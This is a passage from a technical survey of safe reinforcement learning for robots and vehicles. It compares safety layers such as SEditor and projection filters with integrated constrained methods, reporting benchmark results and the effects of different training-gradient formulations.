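Replacing the optimiser with a low-level policy trained with a Lagrangian method raised the cost on PointPush1 from 0 to 24 and lowered the reward from 5.7 to −0.9. This suggests that separation itself did not cause the linear layer's poor result on this task. The optimiser has the advantage of receiving the obstacles' measured positions, and the method assumes that the obstacles stay still. It is also slow, averaging 0.083 seconds per action compared with 0.00017 for the integrated policies.

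### A layer that acts too late

In *Multi-task Safe Reinforcement Learning for Navigating Intersections in Dense Traffic*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) used the linear layer on a simulated car that had to cross an intersection without traffic lights. The car followed a fixed route, so the policy controlled only its speed. The safety signal came from the time to collision, which is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the two approach each other. The layer learned from data generated by a random policy.

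The final tests used CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, and the other cars took no action to avoid the learner's car. The table gives the share of successful crossings without and with the layer. TD3 is a standard learning algorithm, and the attention module helps the policy focus on the most important vehicles.

| Policy | Left turn, without layer | With layer | All three routes, without layer | With layer |
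|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.5% | 39.4% | 63.1% | 63.6% |
| TD3 | 88.6% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 88.5% |
| TD3 with attention | 81.8% | 89.6% | 88.0% | 91.2% |

A layer that prevents collisions should help a random policy most, because that policy makes the most mistakes. Here the layer raised the random policy's success rate by at most two percentage points. Running out of time also counts as a failure, so some of the random policy's failures may not have been collisions.

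Another possible explanation is that the layer detected many dangers too late to avoid them. Its constraint in CARLA requires the time to collision to be at least 3t₀/0.9, where t₀ is the length of a time step. Steps lasted 0.1 seconds in SUMO, the simpler simulator that Liu and colleagues also used. If steps in CARLA were the same length, the minimum was about a third of a second. A car travelling at 9 metres per second, the top speed in SUMO, covers 3 metres in that time but needs about 5 metres to stop, even when braking hard at 8 metres per second squared.

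Training a policy with the safety layer may help more than the layer's last-moment corrections. In the SUMO traffic simulator, Liu and colleagues tested a policy with attention that completed the left turn in 94.5% of episodes without the layer, 94.9% when they added the layer only after training, and 98.3% when the policy trained with it.

### The same safety rule inside and outside the policy

In GUARD, the safety layers and the integrated methods represent danger differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to isolating it by using the same kind of safety rule in an integrated policy and in an external monitor.

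They wanted to correct a weakness of integrated training. Once a policy trained on a yes-or-no cost signal stops violating constraints, it no longer receives any penalty, and its training gradually loses the information about where the danger is. Ma and colleagues replaced this signal with a safety index that rises before a collision:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·ḋ

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest safe distance, ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, and σ, n and k are constants. With σ = 0, n = k = 1 and d_min = 1, a robot at distance 2 approaching at speed 0.5 has an index of 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5. If it approaches at speed 1.5 at the same distance, the index is 0.5. The rule requires a positive index to fall at every step and prevents a negative one from rising above zero.

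The integrated version, SSAC, learns how each action changes the index and uses a Lagrangian method to penalise actions that break the rule. The external monitor projects each proposed action onto the set of actions that obey the rule. To find that set, the monitor has to try actions in a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

Ma and colleagues tested both versions with the Point robot on four navigation tasks, using five random seeds. SSAC had a few violations early in training and none after converging, while CPO and two ordinary Lagrangian methods still had some. The monitored policy eventually earned nearly the same reward as SSAC but learned more slowly. Ma and colleagues suggest that SSAC's early violations gave it useful experience of high-reward behaviour.

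The monitored policy may also have learned more slowly because of its learning algorithm. It used PPO, which discards data after each round of updates, whereas SSAC builds on soft actor-critic, which reuses old data. The slower learning therefore can't be confidently attributed to the monitor. The similar final rewards suggest that, on these simple tasks, having a good measure of danger mattered more than whether that measure was inside or outside the policy.

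The monitor had the practical disadvantage of needing a simulator that could return to an earlier state. Ma and colleagues could not include it in their driving experiment because the traffic simulator could not do this with vehicles. SSAC learned from ordinary experience and did not need such a simulator.

### Newer benchmarks and larger models

GUARD's scores are now several years old, though later papers still use some of its methods as baselines. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a wider set of tests, with 16 algorithms and 54 environments, including tasks with camera images and tasks with several agents. On this benchmark, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that approximate safety filters can match or exceed the performance of constrained methods and greatly reduce violations during training, if the filters leave the policy enough freedom. The poor results of the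 layers tested in GUARD therefore don't apply to every separate filter.

Much of the recent work on integrated training concerns vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and output a robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats fine-tuning such a model as a constrained Markov decision process. It defines the safety requirements, provokes a wide range of unsafe behaviour, and trains the policy to avoid that behaviour under cost limits. On tasks in which a mobile robot handles objects, this reduced the cost of safety violations by 83.58% and raised task performance by 3.85%. Provoking unsafe behaviour addresses the shortage of dangerous data, which is also a problem for pre-trained safety layers.

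*VLSA* (2025) argues instead for a safety layer that engineers can attach to an existing model without retraining it. It says reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective, so nothing in the trained model explicitly enforces a boundary while the robot is working. *SafeDojo* (2026) replies that such additions make a deployed robot safer but don't teach the model to avoid long-term costs. It trains the model on future safety costs predicted by a video world model.

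*ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps safety in policy optimisation but borrows an idea from separate layers. To avoid the constant trade-off between reward and cost in Lagrangian training, it trains a safety critic to estimate from camera images which states are still safe. The policy learns to maximise reward in those states and to recover near unsafe ones. A vision-language model scores the safety of the images, so people don't have to label each step's cost. Compared with *SafeVLA*, *ShieldVLA* lowered the safety cost by an average of 57% and raised the success rate by 0.13 across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks.

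## A safety editor trained at the same time as the policy

A designer can keep a separate safety module and still train it together with the policy. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) introduces SEditor, a system that does this. A task policy, called the utility maximiser, proposes actions, and a second network, the safety editor, changes them. Both networks start from random weights and learn from the same experience. The agent has no prior model of danger and no recorded accidents, so it has to violate constraints to learn what to avoid. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend the method for simulators and other places where violations do little harm.

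### Two networks, two objectives

In each state s, the task policy proposes an action â. The editor receives both s and â and outputs an adjustment Δ. The agent then executes

a = clip(â + 2Δ),

where clipping moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. Suppose the range is −1 to 1 and the proposal is 0.8. An adjustment of −0.1 gives 0.6. An adjustment of −1 gives −1.2, which clipping changes to −1. The factor of 2 lets the editor turn any proposal into any other action, even full speed ahead into full reverse.

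Yu and colleagues chose to add the editor's output to the proposed action because most proposed actions are safe in normal situations, so the right adjustment is usually close to zero. An editor that had to output the whole action would first have to learn to copy the proposed action.

The editor is an ordinary neural network, so its correction can depend on the state and the proposed action in any way, unlike that of the one-step linear layer. It computes the correction in one pass, without solving an optimisation problem. But this calculation doesn't guarantee that the executed action satisfies a constraint.

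Two critics guide the training. Q(s, a) estimates future task reward, and Q_c(s, a) estimates the future *constraint reward*, which is −1 for each step with a violation and 0 for every other step. The task policy's training maximises

E[Q(s, a)],

where a is the executed action. This objective has no safety term, but the policy can earn reward only with actions that have passed through the editor. The editor's training maximises

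E[−d(a, â) + λQ_c(s, a)].

The first term discourages needless changes, the second discourages violations, and λ sets the balance between them. SEditor adjusts λ as in the Lagrangian method, using the violation rate in the newest batch of steps. In the experiments, λ had a learning rate about 33 times that of the networks, so when violations persisted, the second term soon outweighed the first in the editor's objective.

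### Lost reward instead of distance

Earlier layers usually measure d as the squared distance between the two actions. SEditor uses the estimated loss of task reward:

d(a, â) = max(0, Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)).

This is a *hinge loss*. It is zero if the edited action is at least as good for the task as the proposal, and otherwise it equals the difference.

Suppose a racing car's policy proposes driving straight on (steering 0) towards an obstacle. The task critic gives this proposal a value of 100. Steering left (−0.5) or right (+0.5) would avoid the obstacle. The left turn keeps the car on the track and has a value of 98, while the right turn takes it off the track and has a value of 80. Both edits are the same distance from the proposal, so a layer that minimises distance would rank them equally. The hinge loss is 2 for the left turn and 20 for the right, so the editor learns to steer left. A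 sharper left turn (−0.8) with a value of 99 would be better still, although it is further from the proposal.

Yu and colleagues found similar cases in one episode of a trained car. At one point the task policy proposed steering left and the editor steered right, a large change that did not lower the estimated reward. At another, the car was at the edge of the track, and a slight change in steering greatly lowered the estimated reward because the car might miss the next section of track.

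When the hinge loss is positive, the editor in effect maximises Q(s, a) + λQ_c(s, a), the same weighted sum as in the Lagrangian method. When the loss is zero, the editor trains only for safety.

A value-based distance ties the editor to one task. Changing the reward would change the loss for the same edits, so engineers could not reuse the editor as easily as a layer that measures only the distance between actions. The distance is also only as accurate as the task critic.

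A separate layer can use task value too. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, keep a projection onto a known set of safe actions but change how it measures distance. Their filter minimises

(a − â)ᵀW(a − â) over all safe actions a,

where W describes how quickly the task value falls in each direction around the proposal. Suppose the proposal is (0, 0), moving to (x, y) lowers the task value by 5x² + 0.5y², and safety requires x + y ≥ 1. The nearest safe action is (0.5, 0.5), which loses 1.375. The weighted projection chooses about (0.09, 0.91), which loses only 0.45.

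Lin and Xu prove that this choice is the best safe action if the task value has exactly this quadratic shape and the proposal is the best unconstrained action. For other shapes, they bound the loss under further assumptions. In simulation, a quadrotor avoided the obstacles with both kinds of projection, but it followed the planned path more closely with the weighted one. Computing times were similar.

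### What joint training adds

SEditor's safety critic accounts for violations many steps ahead. Its discount factor is 0.99, so a violation expected in 20 steps lowers its estimate by 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, and one in 100 steps lowers it by 0.37. In the earlier coasting spaceship example, the linear layer did nothing until the ship had crossed its limit. An accurate long-horizon critic would give forward thrust a low score while the ship still had room to brake, and the editor would learn to reduce the thrust in time.

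To be accurate, the critic needs data from fast approaches to walls, which random exploration seldom produces. In joint training, the data come from the agent's own attempts at the task. SEditor stores up to 1.6 million steps and trains both networks on samples from this store. If the task policy learns to drive faster, the store gradually fills with faster approaches.

The task policy also has to adapt to the editor. Suppose a policy has learned, without an editor, to drive through a narrow gap between two obstacles. An untrained editor may let the robot through, but a later version may steer it away from the gap. If the policy is frozen, it will keep proposing the same route and the robot may never reach its goal. A policy that is still learning can learn another route. Yu and colleagues say that a task policy trained beforehand can serve as a starting point but must keep learning, because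 each change in the editor changes the effect of the policy's proposals, though they did not test this.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for letting the policy adapt to the safety filter during training. Its filter also adds a learned correction to each action the policy proposes, and the policy is trained on reward alone. On Car-Circle, a simulated driving task, training the policy without letting it adapt to the filter lowered the return from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs from 100% to 98.4%.

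They also froze a fully trained filter and trained a new policy through it, which had a return of 18.5 and was safe in every run. On this task, adapting the policy to the filter was important, but a finished filter didn't need to keep adapting to the policy. But the filter had already been trained on the same task, so the result doesn't show how well it would protect a policy with a different goal.

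### Fourteen tasks with a strict target

Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 12 Safety Gym tasks, in which simulated robots move among obstacles. The tasks combine two robots, three jobs (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two levels of difficulty. The layout changes in every episode. The team increased the number of directions in the robots' distance sensor from 16 to 64 because the original sensor was too coarse for a robot to avoid touching obstacles.

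In two additional racing tasks, the agent controls a car using an overhead image of the track. In SafeRacing, the car must stay on the track. In SafeRacingObstacle, it may leave the track but must not hit obstacles.

The target was at most one violation per 2,000 steps on average, which is 50 times stricter than the usual Safety Gym limit. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the target allows about one violation in every two full-length episodes. Each method was run with nine random seeds and scored by

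min(1, target violation rate / actual violation rate) × (task performance / performance of SAC).

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism. A method that performs 90% as well as SAC but has twice the permitted number of violations scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Having fewer violations than the permitted number does not raise the score.

SEditor averaged 1.10 over the 14 tasks. The best baseline, SAC with a Lagrangian penalty, scored 0.67 with a policy network twice the usual size, so SEditor's advantage did not come simply from having more parameters. Two other methods that penalise violations, FOCOPS and PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, scored 0.11 and 0.04, and plain SAC scored 0.03. On four tasks with the car-like robot, SEditor succeeded about as often as SAC and had up to 200 times fewer violations.

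A score above 1 means SEditor did the task better than unconstrained SAC. Some scores were this high partly because SAC did poorly on those tasks. SEditor's highest score, 1.78, came from a box-pushing task with the simple Point robot, on which SAC had a lower success rate despite ignoring safety. In SafeRacing, the SAC car often got lost because it had no penalty for leaving the track.

The gap also shrank with longer training. After 10 million steps on the Safety Gym tasks, SEditor scored 1.04 and the Lagrangian version of SAC scored 0.89. The Lagrangian version was ahead on two of the 12 tasks and level on three. Much of SEditor's advantage therefore came from learning faster.

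To see where this speed came from, Yu and colleagues plotted 100 routes on the same map at each of several stages of training. After 10% of training, the Lagrangian agent avoided obstacles but stayed in a small area, so it took longer to find the goal. SEditor's agent explored the spaces between obstacles because the editor redirected unsafe actions instead of only penalising them.

The experiment shows that two networks trained together can do better than one network that has to learn both reward and safety. None of the baselines used a pre-trained safety layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two networks would also do better than a task policy with a good layer trained beforehand. Yu and colleagues also left out CPO, which they considered too computationally demanding for their image-processing networks.

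### Which parts of the design mattered

One variant of SEditor replaced the hinge loss with the squared distance between actions. It did about as well as the original on Safety Gym, but its return was much lower on the racing tasks, and it hardly improved during training on SafeRacingObstacle.

Another variant let the editor output the whole action instead of an adjustment. Its task performance was clearly worse on Safety Gym and similar in racing.

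Yu and colleagues attribute both results to the size of the edits. In a box-pushing task, most adjustments were close to zero. Addition makes such small edits easy to learn, and their distance from the proposal reasonably substitutes for lost reward. In the obstacle race, many adjustments were close to −1 or 1, so starting from the proposal helped less and distance was a poor measure of lost reward. They examined only one task of each kind, but the explanation fits the results of both variants.

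### Violations, oscillation and forgetting

SEditor reaches its target violation rate only after learning from many violations. Even late in training, the rate sometimes rose back above the target. Yu and colleagues suggest this may be because each new map requires the agent to apply what it has learned to a new layout, and because neural networks can forget old lessons while learning new ones. A very low rate is also hard to check. Observing ten violations takes about 20,000 steps at a rate of one in 2,000, but about 20 million at one in 2 million.

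The trained agents still made mistakes near obstacles. One car-like robot misjudged the shape of a vase and clipped it with a rear wheel after most of its body had passed. A Point robot went too fast and slid into a moving obstacle. Because the editor and its critic are both learned approximations, SEditor offers no guarantee against such errors.

A policy can also forget abilities it already had when it is retrained for safety. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) compares two ways to make an existing driving policy safer. Retraining all its parameters fixed 45.5% of the scenarios in which the policy had been unsafe, but the retrained policy stayed safe in only 59.5% of those it had previously handled safely. A selective method, which intervened mainly where it estimated the policy to be unsafe, fixed 48.0% of the unsafe scenarios and kept the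 policy safe in 99.1% of the others.

FAITH reduces forgetting by storing old unsafe steps and steps close to danger. It also lets a cautious backup policy act in some training episodes, so that FAITH's safety critic is trained on a wider range of actions. When Zhang and colleagues removed the backup policy's data, the share of safe runs on Car-Circle fell from 100% to 97.7%. On a simpler task, in which the agent controls the acceleration of a point on a line, the share fell to 83.9% on average, with large differences between seeds.

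*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains the safety filter inside a learned model of the environment to reduce violations during learning. The method first fits several versions of the model to recorded data. Predictions are unreliable where the versions disagree. The filter receives 1 point for each simulated step that is safe and stays in the region where predictions are reliable, and a large penalty for leaving that region. The task policy then trains with this filter and collects new data in the environment. These data enlarge the reliable region, so the next filter can allow more actions.

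Eisele and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole on a moving cart and on a simulated walking robot. The method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the other methods, including a Lagrangian one, and at most one failure per seed on the cart task. These counts exclude any failures during the initial data collection. The filter limited exploration on the walking robot, whose return soon stopped improving, and a method without any safety mechanism earned higher returns on both tasks.

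Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, address the lack of a guarantee. In a weighted sum such as SEditor's, a large enough task reward can outweigh a danger. Their method instead caps the task value at the safety value. Leaving out a term for outside disturbances, the critic learns

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, g} + γ min{r + E[max Q(s′, a′) over a′], Q_safe(s, a)}.

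Here r is the reward, g is a safety margin that is negative during a violation, and Q_safe is a safety critic trained alongside Q. If an action has a task value of 50 but a safety value of −3, the second minimum is −3, however high the reward.

Rao and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, learning converges to the best policy that always stays safe. The proof covers problems small enough to store every value in a table, and the strict guarantee no longer holds when neural networks replace the table. In 11 simulated tasks with an adversary disturbing the robot, the neural version had an average safety cost of at most 0.03 per task and earned more reward than a safety filter on ten of them. On a hopping robot, it earned 3,267 compared with the filter's 1,170, although it had a few safety violations and the filter had none.

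### Learning how far away danger is

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, use the agent's experience of danger to inform the policy instead of correcting its actions. Penalties early in training often make an agent so cautious that it stops exploring, and they wanted to prevent this. In a small grid world surrounded by water, for example, their agent learned to move back and forth between a few squares near its starting point. When they gave it each square's distance from the water, it learned to reach the goal.

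In most tasks nobody can supply this distance, so a network called the steps-to-cost model learns it during training. After each episode, the method labels every state with the number of steps that passed before a violation. If the robot collided at step 30, the state at step 27 gets the label 3 and the state at step 10 gets the label 20. If no violation followed, the label is a fixed horizon H, which was 40 or 80 steps. The network learns a probability for each label by minimising

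−log p(t | s),

where t is the recorded label. If the agent visited similar states ten times, collided three steps later on six occasions and stayed safe on the other four, the network should give probabilities of about 0.6 for three steps and 0.4 for H. In practice, it groups neighbouring labels together to keep the output short. The policy receives these probabilities as an extra input alongside the state.

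The training data come from many successive policies, not just the current one. This gives the network examples from a wider range of states and makes its output more stable when the policy changes. The store of past experience has a fixed size and discards the oldest first, so the data stay relevant to what the agent does now.

Mani and colleagues added the model to four existing methods and tested each on four tasks, with five random seeds. Average performance rose and average violations fell in every case. The table shows the results for CPO. Performance is the return, except in the driving task, where it is the success rate.

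| Task | Performance, CPO | With the model | Violations, CPO | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 drops | 4,797 drops |
| Driving in traffic | 8.8% | 47% | 2,715 total cost | 1,997 total cost |
| Point robot reaching goals | 6.3 | 11.6 | 1.61 per 100 steps | 1.49 per 100 steps |
| Point robot pressing buttons | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.64 per 100 steps | 1.53 per 100 steps |

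Performance improved more than safety did. In the two Point tasks, violations fell by only about 7% and stayed above the limit of 1 per 100 steps when averaged over all of training. The results also varied widely between seeds, especially in the driving task.

To find out why the model helped, Mani and colleagues replaced its output with a single probability of failure under the current policy. This gave no improvement, probably because CPO's own cost critic already contains that information. A full distribution learned only from the current policy's data did help, but less than one learned from many policies' data.

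They also tested whether the model could be trained in advance, by training it on the button task, freezing it and using it for the goal task. A new policy learned faster with the frozen model than without any model, but a model trained from scratch on the goal task gave better final performance. When they let the transferred model keep learning, it matched that final performance and met the cost limit sooner.

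The fixed horizon limits how early the model can signal danger to the policy. On a long one-way road that ends in a crash, the first states are already dangerous, but the model rates them as safe because the crash is beyond the horizon.

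## Training the policy through the layer or around it

SEditor's two networks learn together, but many designers start with a finished layer and keep it fixed while the policy learns. If the policy proposes an action of 0.9 and the layer changes it to 0.5 before the robot executes it, the learning algorithm has to credit the reward to one of the two actions. It credits 0.9 if the layer is treated as part of the environment, and 0.5 if the layer is treated as the policy's last step. Markgraf and colleagues compared these approaches for layers that use projection.

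### Two formulas for the gradient

Let a = π(s) be the proposed action in state s, and let ã = Φ(s, a) be the executed one, where Φ is the projection. Algorithms such as DDPG, whose policy gives one action per state, improve the policy by following the slope of the critic. If the layer is part of the world, the policy gradient is

∇J = E[∇π(s) · ∇Q(s, a)].

The policy gradient multiplies how the proposed action changes with the policy's parameters by how the expected return changes with the proposed action. The critic trains on proposed actions, so Q(s, 0.9) estimates the return after the policy proposes 0.9, including the effect of any correction by the safety layer. This is the ordinary formula, so engineers can use an existing algorithm unchanged.

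If the layer is the policy's last step, the critic trains on executed actions and the chain rule adds a factor:

∇J = E[∇π(s) · ∇Φ(s, a) · ∇Q(s, ã)].

The new factor, ∇Φ(s, a), is the Jacobian of the projection, a matrix that describes how the executed action changes when the proposed action changes slightly. To compute it, the algorithm must differentiate the solution of the projection problem, which adds time to every update.

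If the critic is trained on executed actions but the policy is updated as if the layer did not exist, the update leaves out the layer's Jacobian. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that this omission generally biases the gradient. The critic also has to score proposed actions outside its training range, such as 0.9 when it has only trained on actions up to 0.5.

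*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) tests the shortcut on simulated robots with limits on their joint torques or power. On a two-joint arm with a tight torque limit, the shortcut earned an average return of −4.7, compared with 17.8 when the critic trained on proposed actions. On a walking robot with two limits, the average return was 856 with the shortcut and 3,959 without it. The two versions did about equally well on several other tasks.

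### The same best policy

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both correct approaches have the same optimal value function. A policy that proposes 0.9 in the first approach corresponds to one that outputs 0.5 in the second, and both produce the same movements and rewards. Conversely, any policy that outputs only safe actions can propose those actions in the first approach, and the layer won't change them. Both approaches can therefore reach the same returns. The proof assumes that a safe action always exists and that the safe actions in each state form a convex set, so that every proposal has exactly one closest safe action.

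The theorem doesn't show whether the layer reduces reward. Oh and colleagues address that question in their proof for perfect filters. The theorem also doesn't show which approach is more likely to find a good policy, and training rarely finds the best policy when states and actions are continuous.

For some algorithms the choice makes no difference even during training. A stochastic policy draws each proposal from a probability distribution, and its gradient is

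∇J = E[A · ∇log π(a|s)],

where A is the advantage. This formula raises the probability of proposals that did better than average and needs no derivative of the projection. Gros and colleagues prove that it stays unbiased with a projection layer if A describes the executed action and log π(a|s) describes the proposed one. The probability density of the executed action would be unusable, because many different proposals land on the same boundary point and the density there is infinite.

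Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm of this type, estimates the advantage A using only rewards and state values. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, because these are the same in both approaches, the two approaches make identical updates from the same starting point.

### Different proposals, same action

Suppose actions above 0.5 are unsafe, and the safety layer lowers them to 0.5. Proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 then lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*.

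In one dimension, the projection is Φ(a) = min(a, 0.5), which has a slope of 1 below 0.5 and 0 above it. Suppose the best action is 0.3, and the return after executing ã is −(ã − 0.3)². At ã = 0.5, the slope of the return is −0.4, so slowing down would increase the return. But if the policy proposes 0.9, the gradient through the projection is 0 × (−0.4) = 0. The policy keeps proposing 0.9 and the robot keeps executing 0.5, unless updates for other states happen to change this proposal too. If the policy instead proposes 0.45, the gradient is 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3, and the policy moves towards 0.3.

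Aliasing does no harm in this state if 0.5 is the best safe action, since the layer already produces it. The problem arises when the best action lies inside the safe range and the policy starts outside it.

When the action has two dimensions, the layer may remove only part of the gradient. Suppose the first entry of the action moves the robot towards a wall and must not exceed 0.5, while the second moves it along the wall. The layer changes a proposal of (0.9, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.2). If the slope of the return there is (−0.4, 0.6), the gradient that reaches the policy is (0, 0.6). The layer has removed the component perpendicular to the boundary, so the policy can learn to move faster along the wall but not to approach it more slowly. If a second wall limits the second entry to 0.5 as well, the layer changes a proposal of (0.9, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5), the corner where both limits apply, and no gradient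 reaches the policy.

For a single flat constraint with sensitivities g, as in the 2018 layer, the Jacobian is

∇Φ = I − ggᵀ / (gᵀg),

where I is the identity matrix. With g = (0.1, 0), this removes the first entry of the gradient and keeps the second. Gros and colleagues derive the general version, which also covers curved boundaries. If the safe actions fill a circle and the proposal lies at twice the circle's radius, the component along the boundary survives at half its size.

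If a learned layer's values for g are all half what they should be, the formula still gives the same Jacobian. But if the layer has learned (0, 0.1) instead of (0.1, 0), it removes movement along the wall from the gradient and keeps movement towards the wall. Markgraf and colleagues computed their safe sets from equations of motion, so their experiments don't test such errors.

### How an imperfect critic helps

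Treating the layer as part of the world doesn't remove aliasing. A perfectly accurate critic would give the actions 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 the same value, so its slope above 0.5 would be zero. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

A real critic is a neural network with a fairly smooth output. In the example, the true return falls from 0 at a proposal of 0.3 to −0.04 at 0.5 and then stays level. A smooth curve fitted to these values can't level off abruptly at 0.5, so it may continue to fall a little past it. A policy that proposes 0.6 then gets a small push in the right direction. When the gradient passes through the projection, the policy gets no push even if the critic makes this error, because the Jacobian multiplies the critic's slope by zero.

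Treating the safety layer as part of the environment does not reliably help the policy. In a small demonstration, Markgraf and colleagues trained a critic for one state of a simulated quadrotor and then updated the proposed action 50 times. With the layer treated this way, the proposed action never entered the safe set, and its projection onto that set was not the best safe action.

Stochastic policies are less affected because they sample on both sides of the limit. If proposals have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31% fall below the limit of 0.5, and training lowers the mean because those proposals earn higher returns. With a mean of 0.9, only about 2% fall below the limit, so learning may be slow.

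### Penalties for being corrected

The usual remedy, when the layer is part of the world, is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the squared size of the correction:

h = w‖a − ã‖².

With w = 1, the penalty is 0.16 for a proposal of 0.9 and 0.01 for a proposal of 0.6. The critic's values for the two proposals now differ, and its slope points back towards the safe set. A constant penalty for every intervention would be the same for both proposals, so the critic would be flat between them. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the critic's value for an action also reflects the corrections that the action will cause later.

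However, the penalty changes the goal of training. If the robot's reward is highest at exactly 0.5, a policy that explores around this value exceeds it about half the time and is penalized. With a large w, the policy may learn to stay well below the limit even though the layer would have kept it safe.

A reward penalty can't restore the gradient when the algorithm differentiates through the projection, because the Jacobian still removes the same component. Earlier work therefore subtracts the squared correction directly from the policy's training objective. At a proposal of 0.9 with w = 1, this term pulls the proposal down with a strength of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The pull weakens to 0.2 at 0.6 and to zero at the boundary, 0.5, so it doesn't move the policy on to the better action at 0.3. The term also doesn't account for later corrections.

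Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic instead, which learns only the penalties. It takes the proposed action as input and trains towards the target

w‖a − ã‖² + γQ_pen(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and proposal. The policy gradient becomes

∇J = E[∇π(s) · ∇Φ(s, a) · ∇Q(s, ã)] − E[∇π(s) · ∇Q_pen(s, a)].

The second term bypasses the projection, so the Jacobian can't cancel it. It can also push a proposal past the boundary into the safe set, because Q_pen includes future penalties. For example, driving at 0.5 may be safe now but bring the robot so close to a wall that the layer has to correct its next action. Once the proposal is inside the safe set, the reward gradient works normally again.

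Pham and colleagues had tried a different remedy on a simulated six-joint arm that had to reach a target past an obstacle. They updated the policy twice on each batch of experience, first on the proposed actions with a penalty for violating the constraints, then on the corrected actions with the original reward. The arm reached an average reward of 700 after 3,250 episodes. It needed 4,950 episodes when they used only the proposed actions, without a penalty, and 5,350 without the safety layer. When they used only the corrected actions, the arm never learned to reach the target. They suggest that the corrected actions were at first too different from the actions the policy proposed to represent the policy, which fits Gros and colleagues' warning about using the wrong action's probability.

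Designers can also replace the projection with a mapping that sends different proposals to different actions. Kasaura and colleagues propose *radial squashing*, which shrinks every action towards the centre of the safe set. If the safe range runs from −0.5 to 0.5, a proposal of 0.6 becomes about 0.42 and one of 0.9 becomes about 0.47, so the gradient never vanishes completely. But the layer also changes proposals that were already safe, such as 0.4, which becomes 0.33.

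Q-learning has no separate policy and picks the action with the highest estimated value. Gros and colleagues recommend abandoning projection for it. The closest safe action may not be the best one, as in Lin and Xu's example. The algorithm can instead search the safe actions for the one with the highest estimated value.

### Four tasks with a fixed layer

Markgraf and colleagues tested both approaches on four simulated tasks. The policy had to hold a pendulum upright in the first and keep a quadrotor steady in the second. In the third, a robot had to navigate past three obstacles, at least one of which stood between it and the goal. In the fourth, the policy controlled a building's battery and heat pump, balancing electricity costs against a comfortable temperature. The safety layer was active in every version, so the comparison is about reward, not safety.

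They used A2C for stochastic policies and TD3, an improved version of DDPG, for deterministic ones. They trained each version seven times and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows average returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. Each remedy's result is from the best of the four weights, which slightly favours the remedies over the plain versions.

| Task | Layer as world | With reward penalty | Layer as policy | With extra loss term | With penalty critic |
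|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, treating the safety layer as part of the environment worked clearly better than differentiating through it on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. Several runs that differentiated through the layer never converged, as one would expect from vanishing gradients.

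With remedies, the second approach overtook the first on the navigation and energy tasks, extended its lead on the pendulum and came close on the quadrotor. Both additions to the second approach improved it everywhere, and statistical tests found that at least one of them always matched or beat the first approach with a reward penalty. But returns varied widely. On the navigation task, the standard deviations for the table's five versions were between 18 and 23, larger than most of the differences between the versions' returns. The paper also reports identical figures under TD3 and A2C for the extra loss term on the energy task, at every weight. Two different algorithms would not produce identical figures by chance, so the −13.6 may be a copying error.

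Which remedy worked better depended on whether the best safe action was inside the safe set or on its boundary. In the balancing tasks it was often well inside, and the policy can learn such actions with the penalty critic but not with the extra loss term. In the navigation task the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so the best safe action was usually on the boundary, and the simpler loss term did better.

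Reward penalties sometimes prevented corrections but worsened task performance. In the building, a penalty weight of 1 reduced corrections from 17 per episode to none, but it also lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. The pendulum policy already needed almost no corrections, so the penalty had few to prevent, and a weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5.

Plain A2C failed on the pendulum, with a return of −177. A reward penalty raised the return to −25 at a weight of 0.5 but only to −156 at a weight of 2. The extra loss term, applied to the mean of the policy's distribution, gave returns of about −7 to −8 at every weight. On the navigation task, plain A2C did best, with a return of −19.5. A penalty with a weight of 2 lowered the return to −56 and, although it was meant to reduce interventions, increased them from 57 to 100 per episode.

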